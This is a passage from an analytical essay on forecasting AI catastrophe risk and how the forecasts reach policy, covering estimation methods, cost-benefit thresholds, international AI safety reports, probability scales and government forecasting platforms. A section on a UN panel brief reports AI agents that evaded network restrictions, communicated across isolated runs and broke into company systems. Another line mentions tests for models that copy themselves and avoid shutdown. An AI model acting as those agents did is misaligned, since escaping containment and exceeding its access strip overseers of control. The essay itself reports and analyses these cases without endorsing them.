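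They call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong. The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. An organiser could also count how many of the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to 500 unrelated events and none happens, her estimates are almost certainly too high.

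No tournament has included nearly that many questions about rare events, since FRI's had only 172 on all subjects. Existing records therefore can't show who is good at estimating very small risks. Someone who passed such a test on dam failures and bank collapses might still misjudge the risks of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Their third reason is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will report the top of her range, because the logarithmic penalty is infinite for someone who says 0% and is wrong. But she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, as they explain in a footnote. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she should say about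 1%, which is also the right figure to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

### How the available methods compare

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, are less pessimistic. They reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on four criteria:

- rigour, or how well the method uses the limited evidence
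- uncertainty, or how well it measures doubt and corrects bias
- accessibility, or whether a small research group could carry it out
- utility, or whether the results are credible and help people choose policies

These are their ratings for seven of the methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
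| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Network of conditional probabilities | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale model, as in climate science | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are informal, but they show why the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion, and most researchers had simply averaged survey responses. Researchers have no large-scale model of AI catastrophe to adapt.

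Having data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, which differed by a factor of more than ten million even though both used the same simple model. A government that accepted only probabilities based on past cases could still face experts who disagreed far more than those in the tournament.

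Beard and colleagues recommended Delphi studies and similar methods for estimating AI risk, and researchers have since tried them. Experts in the MIT study and FRI's tournament still disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophe was. These methods may have removed some misunderstandings, but they didn't produce a figure that a sceptical minister would have to accept.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), a reply to the review, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) pointed out that the methods that score well on the other three criteria tend to be the hardest to use. Beard and his co-authors accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but thought researchers could easily do better both on those criteria and on ease of use. Some improvements, such as writing out one's reasoning and saying how unsure one is, take almost no effort. The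 original review suggests that researchers skip these steps to protect their reputations, because a confident number looks more credible.

Baum also questioned whether every decision needs a number. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, a government should take it whatever the size of the risk. He added that decision-makers are often more interested in the analysis behind a number than in the number itself.

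### Who supplies the estimates

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that these estimates come from a small group of similar people. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors supply much of the field's funding. Many of its leading figures are moral philosophers who believe that a technologically advanced future could contain vastly more happiness than the present.

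The meaning of a probability of existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Under one influential definition, it includes any future in which humanity never reaches full technological maturity, even if people live well on Earth for another billion years. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported his figure as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower event. Cremer and Kemp think numbers like this make personal intuitions look scientific.

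Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a view can be true even if the group holding it is unrepresentative. But agreement within a small, like-minded group is weak evidence that the view is true. In the tournament, this criticism applies more to the experts than to the superforecasters, who had fewer ties to effective altruism.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate policies for reducing these risks, and ordinary people to approve those policies. That makes sense for deciding how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it. It is less promising for estimating the risk, because a few examples of rare events greatly changed the public's answers in FRI's survey. An assembly could decide what a safeguard is worth and leave a more varied group of experts to estimate the range of probabilities.

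Cremer and Kemp distrust the estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but reach almost the opposite conclusion about policy. They complain that researchers on existential risk rarely consider bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development. Officials who decide that the estimates are worthless therefore still need other grounds for choosing a policy.

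### What happens when nobody states a number

Ezra Karger of FRI told Rodriguez and Harris that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large. Once experts' figures are public, people who are much less worried can say so and explain what they think the experts missed. Karger compares this to surveys of expected inflation and growth, which economists have run since the 1960s. However, economists soon learn how accurate their inflation forecasts were, which is harder to do with forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

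FRI's 2023 follow-up to the tournament is better support for his view. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. FRI then asked both groups about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including AI causing the population to fall by half. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. The wider definition may explain some of the convergence, but much of the disagreement seems to have been about when AI becomes dangerous. The groups might never have found this out if they had only called the risk "serious" or "negligible".

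Karger concedes that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities reliably. He also accepts that a policymaker will struggle to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online. He defends numbers as a way to locate disagreements, which doesn't require them to be accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help even with that. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower, or around 0.015%. These two figures show their disagreement with Khan more clearly than a label like "techno-optimist" does.

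Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) asks by how much. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in this debate. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also depends on a judgement about human extinction caused by AI, for which they say there are no past cases and no theory. They argue in their defence that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This rule is reasonable for a ban on open models, but it is less convincing for a cheap safety test.

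Hickman also imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times her starting estimate. If she had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have caught the mistake. But Hickman works on forecasts for a living, so the mistake in the example also shows how hard it is to think clearly about very small probabilities.

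Government budgets can imply a probability too. Richard Posner, an American judge, estimated that a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion. According to the magazine Reason, he noted that the government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such attacks. He divided the annual spending by the cost of an attack to get an implied annual probability of 1 in 500,000, but thought the real chance was much higher.

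Posner's figure of 1 in 500,000 is better understood as a break-even point, the probability above which the spending is worthwhile, than as evidence of what anyone in government believed. The calculation also assumes that the research removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50,000.

### One safeguard at three probabilities

Suppose an AI safeguard costs 1 unit, perhaps £1 billion, and would halve a possible loss of 1,000 units. It saves 500 units if the catastrophe happens and nothing if it doesn't. The break-even probability is

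cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented) = 1 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.2%

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected saving | Expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 units | −0.5 units |
| 1% | 5 units | +4 units |
| 10% | 50 units | +49 units |

If one minister puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, only the second should pay for the safeguard, so they need to settle their disagreement or compromise. If their estimates are 1% and 10%, both should pay, and they can leave the disagreement unresolved, at least until someone proposes a more expensive safeguard. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are also both above the threshold for paying.

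The safeguard's cost determines which disagreements about the risk affect the decision. If it costs 20 units, the break-even probability is 4%, so the ministers who put the risk at 1% and 10% disagree about what to do. At 100 units, it is 20%, and all three ministers should reject the safeguard. If 1 unit of other benefits, for example from protecting companies against ordinary theft, is enough to cover the cost, the safeguard is worth having even if the risk of catastrophe is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such policies, and Baum's point about actions without a downside also supports them.

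Baum disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about measures that require large sacrifices. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2019) says nobody needs a risk analysis to decide to turn off a light. But restricting AI could deprive society of many benefits, possibly including protection against other catastrophes. He thinks quantitative analysis is important for such decisions, however difficult. Governments therefore most need good probabilities when considering these measures, which Narayanan and Kapoor fear they will use bad probabilities to justify.

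A minister who doesn't know whom to believe could average the estimates. Suppose she gives the 10% estimate a 2% chance of being right and the 0.1% estimate a 98% chance. Her overall probability is about 0.3%, so she should buy the safeguard for 1 unit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If the possible loss is large enough, one alarming guess can justify almost any expense. The problem is worst when analysts count everyone who might ever live. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* instead uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend more. That keeps the loss finite, but the minister still needs some evidence for the 10% estimate before she gives it even a 2% chance of being right, because the same reasoning would otherwise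 require her to budget for the aliens too.

### What the calculation leaves out

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. If the safeguard costs 1 unit every year, the break-even point is 0.2% a year, which adds up to about 14% by 2100. Neither of the tournament's medians comes close to that.

To decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile, policymakers also need to know the probability of catastrophe without it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the forecast risk of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Similarly, the superforecasters had more faith than the experts in regulation and caution, which may be one reason their estimate was only 0.38%. A minister who used that figure to argue against regulation could therefore make the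 risk higher than the forecast.

Safeguards can themselves do harm, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and to build up secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. For technologies that could destroy civilisation, Nick Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones. Suppose our safeguard gives the state new powers and so adds a 0.5% chance of entrenched authoritarian rule, which would also be a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss from adopting the safeguard rises from 1 unit to 6, and the break-even point rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. The minister who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% should now reject the safeguard, while the one who puts it at 10% should still adopt it, so their disagreement now affects the decision.

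The formula cannot account for rights. Few people would let the police search every home just because the expected benefits exceeded the expected harms. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they fall on. A ban on open-weight models would mainly burden the people who build with them, while everyone would share the protection.

Other omissions make the safeguard look worse than it is. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a loss from which the country couldn't recover. How much more may depend on the other dangers it faces. An article in an American Economic Association journal argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail for global disasters, because protection against one changes how much people will pay for protection against another. A ministry that assesses each safeguard separately could therefore choose the wrong combination.

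The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. The sceptics in FRI's follow-up would refuse the safeguard at their estimate of 0.1%. But they said their estimate would rise to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They saw only about a 1% chance of that finding by 2030. A minister who agrees with them could refuse to buy the safeguard now and commit to buying it if that finding is made, provided there would still be time to put it in place before the danger arises.

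## International scientific reports and how they word uncertainty

A minister who waits for better evidence needs someone to tell her when it has arrived. Few people in her department have time to read METR's evaluations, the tournament papers and the laboratory trials and work out where they conflict. Governments have faced the same problem with climate science since the 1980s, and they responded by commissioning assessment reports. For these, a large group of scientists reads the published research and writes down what it supports, where experts disagree and what nobody knows.

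### From scattered studies to one text

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors, and a board of scientists chooses among the nominees. The authors write several drafts, and outside experts and governments comment on them. Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets a government hold up a line it dislikes. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report.

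*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process without that last step. The mandate comes from the Bletchley summit. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD, and the AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. More than 30 writers work under Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility for the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to government-nominated experts, senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", so a nominated expert can object to a sentence but can't veto it.

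The published list of nominators has 29 countries, including China, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on it, although American companies build many of the leading models. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). A government that nominates someone accepts the process but does not endorse the text, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent any government's views.

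Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have both argued that governments shouldn't base policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Other contributors forecast such risks professionally. This mix of contributors may be one reason the executive summary gives no probability of extinction or any other catastrophe.

### Evidence without recommendations

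Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, a rule that helps keep governments with opposing policies in the same process. A country that would never license AI developers can still accept a finding about cyberattacks. But findings and recommendations can be hard to tell apart. The executive summary describes layers of several safeguards as a more robust way to manage risk, and IISD wrote that the report "recommends" them. Bengio and colleagues also call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". Most people would call that advice, though it is too general to help a legislator decide which law to pass.

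The International AI Safety Report's main idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in an ineffective or harmful measure, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Active Site's laboratory trial later found that models from the middle of that year gave novices little or no help. A law passed in 2025 to keep novices away from such models might have targeted the wrong people. But a government that waited for the trial got results for models that companies had already replaced.

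A government can ease this dilemma by paying for a repeat of the trial, or by passing a rule that expires after two years unless parliament renews it. Such measures reduce the harm from being wrong in either direction. They work less well for irreversible decisions, such as whether to let a company publish the weights of a dangerous model.

Bengio and colleagues focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the dilemma is worst. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

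### Planning from the range for 2030

According to the executive summary, it is "plausible that progress could slow or plateau", or "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically", over the rest of the decade. The summary reports little agreement among experts on which is most likely. It illustrates the range with the OECD's four scenarios and gives each a historical parallel: the speed of passenger aircraft (which levelled off after 1960), the discovery of antibiotics, the growth of computing power on chips, and the falling cost and rising speed of DNA sequencing. The parallels show that technologies have followed all four paths, but they aren't evidence about which one AI is on.

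A ministry can use this range to reject a plan that works only if AI keeps improving at its present rate, but not to set a budget, because "plausible" might mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

Some of the missing numbers are in the chapter on capabilities. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An official who reads only the executive summary sees the word "plausible" but not these estimates. The chapter also includes a forecast from FRI's experts that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. An energy department can plan from that figure because it gives a quantity and a date, though the department would also want to know how much the experts disagreed.

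Other numbers went out of date quickly. FRI's experts had given even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. By mid-2026 the best score was 88%, on a selection that includes research-level problems. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI might complete software projects lasting several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027 or 2028 if the trend continued. In May 2026, three months after the report came out, METR's estimate reached about three hours at the same success rate, though on a new set of tasks.

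The phrase "by 2030" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the start or the end of the year. The report starts from tasks of about 30 minutes in late 2025 and a doubling time of seven months, and concludes that AI could do tasks lasting several days by 2030. On those assumptions, the length would be about 58 hours at the start of 2030 and 190 hours at the end. At eight hours a day and five days a week, that is about a week and a half of work or nearly five weeks. A department that wants to know whether AI could take over a month-long project this decade has to do this calculation, because the report's wording is too vague to answer the question.

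### Updates between editions

The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so some of its evidence was old when it appeared. To shorten the delay, Bengio's team publishes Key Updates between the annual editions. One in October 2025 covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks, and another in November covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

An update can come out quickly because the team revisits only one part of the subject, so officials have to read it alongside an older text whose other chapters have not been revised. Someone who combined the October update on capabilities with the January 2025 edition's account of safeguards would have been comparing new models with safeguards from an earlier period.

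### The UN's panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel's findings are not subject to UN review, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Because governments don't approve the panel's text, its resemblance to the IPCC, to which SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) likens it, is limited.

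The members come from 37 countries. Eight are African, compared with two of the 272 experts in the MIT team's Delphi study. Two are American despite the American vote. Bengio is a co-chair with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, so the two reports are not independent of each other.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It covers many more subjects than Bengio's other report, including farming, schools and children's rights. Military uses are outside the panel's mandate, even though respondents to the UN's Pulse Check had ranked AI in armed conflict second among their concerns.

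The preliminary report is vaguer about the future. It sorts expected developments into short, medium and long term without saying how many years each covers, and attaches no probabilities. For the long term, it lists self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology. It calls these possible trajectories, but a few pages earlier it says the field is advancing towards self-improving systems "ultimately", which makes them sound inevitable. It also says the gap between capabilities and risk management "may" lead to catastrophe. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science currently cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is a fair statement of ignorance, but it would be true whether the risk were one in a million or one in three.

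The report cites a large survey in which the median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2.0% if AI progressed rapidly. The main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution, while a footnote describes it as total growth, much of which might have happened without AI. A finance ministry would need to check the survey before using the figure. More usefully, the footnote also reports that most of the disagreement was among experts considering the same AI scenario, so even a perfect forecast of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement about productivity unresolved.

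Other slips suggest haste. According to the body of the report, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to over 60% of jobs, names no country and gives the starting date as 1945. Members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous".

Like Bengio's other team, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it doesn't always manage this. In the section on democracy, its members write that the most urgent change required is to regulate the design of AI systems that persuade people, and not just their output. Politicians are free to prescribe policy, and the UN Secretary-General told governments "do not wait" when the report was released (UN News, 2026). He was taking a side in the evidence dilemma rather than reporting a scientific finding.

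### A brief on one incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said in a July press release that it plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. It also writes short briefs on new developments, and published one on 21 September. At the end of that month, its website listed only that brief and the preliminary report.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it says that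 stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments.

The International AI Safety Report and the panel's brief differ on loss of control partly because they define it differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the report that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September, the panel announced that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The report defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that a company ends after some weeks could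 therefore meet the panel's definition but not the report's.

The press release is also more dramatic than the brief, which declines to predict. It includes the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". On the day the press release came out, several members criticised alarming language about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree. The reports would do well to make the same distinction, for example by using a verbal probability scale.

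### What "likely" means

A verbal probability scale is a list of phrases with a fixed range of percentages for each. The IPCC has one, and British intelligence analysts use another, called the probability yardstick.

| IPCC phrase | Probability | British intelligence phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
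| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A British intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "likely" includes everything that is "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, which discourages analysts from arguing over whether something is 76% or 79% probable.

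IPCC authors also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. They generally add a likelihood only when the evidence is good enough to quantify, so they can report low confidence without giving a percentage. A similar scale would therefore not force AI researchers to invent a probability of extinction.

Neither AI report sets out such a scale where it explains its methods, and neither gives percentages for words like "likely" and "may". A scale alone would not make every forecast testable. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they give no date and no measure of "wide", so nobody could ever show the forecast to be wrong. A scale would help more with their forecast that energy shortages will likely not stop the growth of computing power before the end of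 the decade. "Likely" would mean a chance of at least 66% on the IPCC's scale and between 55% and 75% on the British one, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to build a power station.

Scales don't remove all misunderstanding. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors had intended, even with the official definitions to hand. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence itself included the percentages, which would add only a few characters to a sentence in an AI report.

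### Acceptance, speed and precision

In August 2024, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's Martin School argued that one body could hardly be both broadly accepted and quick. Their paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, proposed two separate but coordinated tracks. The UN would cover AI's effects broadly and involve its member states, while an independent annual report would concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. Governments have ended up with something close to this arrangement.

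| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments decide | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate reviewers | Approve the members |
| Usual interval | Five to seven years | One year, with updates | One year, with briefs |
| Sets out a probability scale | Yes | No | No |

The UN panel published its brief about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been impossible if governments had had to approve every line. To publish that quickly, it released the text unedited. The brief also has weaker government backing than an IPCC report, because a government that voted for the panel's 40 members in February can still reject what they write.

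The missing American vote matters in practice because the United States has, by the panel's own figures, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The panel also reports that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. The 117 votes in favour give the panel standing in countries that other AI surveys have barely reached, but they don't give it access to American AI laboratories.

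A report can use precise language even when many governments are involved. The IPCC has the most demanding approval process of the three, yet its language is the most exact because it agreed on its vocabulary in advance and has decades of measurements to apply it to. Writers on AI lack such measurements, and for loss of control they may lack them for years. But they could agree on a vocabulary now and use it first on topics such as electricity, chips and test scores, where readers would soon see how often events called "likely" had happened.

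## How forecasts reach decisions, and why many do not

In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sharply cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete to double. A health department that had set its two-year security budget in January would have based it on an outdated estimate, and its finance director would be unlikely to reopen the budget a few weeks later.

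The department would have had trouble using the new figure even if it had arrived in time. AISI measures what AI can do on test tasks, while the department wants to know how many hospitals will lose access to their records. The figure doesn't include the probability of an attack or a comparison of how many attacks would succeed with and without faster security fixes. And if the department, the hospitals and the national cyber agency each thought that one of the others was responsible, none of them would act on even a perfect forecast.

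Most forecasts of AI risk fail to get past one of these points. Many arrive late. The British government published its first full scenarios 18 months after writing them, and the OECD's evidence on AI progress was already months old when its paper came out. Sarma and colleagues at RAND had the same problem. They drafted their review of AGI forecasting between October and December 2025, and within a 25-day stretch of that period four leading companies each released a major new model.

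Too few forecasts show how a policy decision would change the outcome, and Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials have underused them. The study that estimated biological risk with and without safeguards is one exception. Sarma and colleagues also say that ad hoc efforts rarely lead to planning based on forecasts, and that senior officials probably have to direct it.

Officials may also ignore forecasts because they had no part in making them. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* warns of this and describes a remedy, in which officials propose several policies and forecasters estimate each one's chance of success. These estimates would at least concern choices that someone is about to make. But forecasters would never assess a policy that the officials had not thought of or did not like.

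### Government forecasting platforms

Britain and the United States have both had platforms where large numbers of people made forecasts for government analysts. The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that in about a year 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. That is an average of only about eight each, although around 200 people took part regularly. Forecasters used public information to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date.

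The site ranks its users by accuracy, but there appears to be no public evaluation of how accurate the group as a whole has been. The site's best documented effect is on analysts' attention. In October 2020, users' answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought, and other people in government looked at the risk more closely. The higher estimate proved right. It is not known whether any minister then acted differently.

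The American platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and passed to RAND in February 2024. A year earlier, INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters identical questions, including some on AI, and compare the answers. This was a good idea because Cosmic Bazaar's users work inside governments, whereas anyone could join INFER. Neither programme seems to have published the comparison.

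In May 2025, RAND described its Forecasting Initiative as aiming to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but the platform has since closed. According to its archive, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons, and 298 of the 409 questions were scored. The archive gives no reason for the closure, which therefore does not prove that the forecasts were useless.

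Its accuracy is also less clear than the rankings suggest. The platform ranked people by relative Brier score, which compares a person's squared error with that of other forecasters. If the crowd gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the crowd's squared error is 0.81. Someone who said 80% has an error of 0.64 and beats the crowd, but either forecast would have badly misled an official who relied on it.

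*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) says that 50 selected forecasters consistently beat the crowd that year. The programme picked people who had already performed well, so this is some evidence that skill lasts, though the group's meetings with subject experts may also have helped. For a government, it matters more whether the crowd was well calibrated. Researchers can now check this because the archive preserves the crowd's forecasts over time and the outcomes of the scored questions.

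They would also need to know whether the platform did better than the analysts a government already employs. This can be tested. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compares ordinary intelligence reports with a prediction market that several hundred people used regularly inside a group of American agencies.

The 2024 overview describes projects on Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections, security in Africa and China's ability to make advanced chip-making tools. In the China project, RAND staff were comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of their own analysts, and expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". The overview reports no resulting policy changes, but it came out only three months after RAND fully launched the platform, which is too soon to expect many.

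Forecasts may have more influence than outsiders can see. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to the methods that intelligence analysts already use. If it works like that, a forecast might change one sentence in a briefing, and nobody outside could trace its effect. But the people who run a forecasting platform could trace it by asking officials to write down their preferred option before and after seeing the crowd's forecast. After 50 decisions, they would know how often the forecast had changed a choice and could start to ask whether it had changed it for the better.

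### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that reaches decision-makers may change the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was growing steadily. The semiconductor industry built its plans around the trend, and companies expected to lose business if they fell behind it. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress can likewise speed up that progress by attracting money and skilled people.

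A warning can prompt action that prevents the harm, which makes a good forecaster look bad. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious attack on hospitals a 30% chance. The government believes her and speeds up its security fixes, which cuts the chance to 5%, and no attack happens. Her squared error is 0.09, while a complacent rival who said 5% from the start scores much better, with an error of 0.0025. An organiser could compare them more fairly by asking each for two forecasts, one with the faster fixes and one without. But only the forecasts with the faster fixes could be scored, so the organiser still couldn't show that her warning was right.

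Forecasts by AI companies raise a different problem, because these companies can gain from their own predictions. A developer that predicts AGI within three years may find it easier to raise money. It may also believe the prediction, and it may be right. But an official can't tell how much of the prediction comes from knowledge and how much from commercial interest.

Companies can also influence forecasts through the data behind them. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, though it differed substantially from the version Meta released. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases.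 Neither case shows that the scores were false, but a forecaster who extends a trend through them can't be sure what that trend measures.

As a remedy, they propose that several independent institutions repeat influential forecasts, challenge the assumptions and compare the predictions with what happens. They note that climate modellers and macroeconomists already face this sort of scrutiny. In AI, a handful of small teams produced the models that shape opinion, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce their results.

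The RAND review raises the question of how independent such work can be, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted it under human direction. The researchers found no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, which is reassuring about the errors they caught. But if the models left out arguments in a way that favored one side, that would be much harder to notice than a citation to a paper that doesn't exist.

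### Forecasts as a formal duty

Some governments have tried to keep forecasts from going unread by making them part of someone's job. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives that job to developers. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework for keeping the most serious risks from their models acceptable. METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on that chapter, with a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers", roughly the dates by which a company expects its models to reach the next level of risk.

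METR warns that its sample may not match the Code exactly. Still, a company that fills in that section records a dated forecast about its own products. It has some reason to choose a late date, since an early one could bring forward expensive safeguards. A regulator could best check for this by keeping the estimates and seeing which companies' models repeatedly arrive earlier than forecast. Signing the Code is optional, because companies can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

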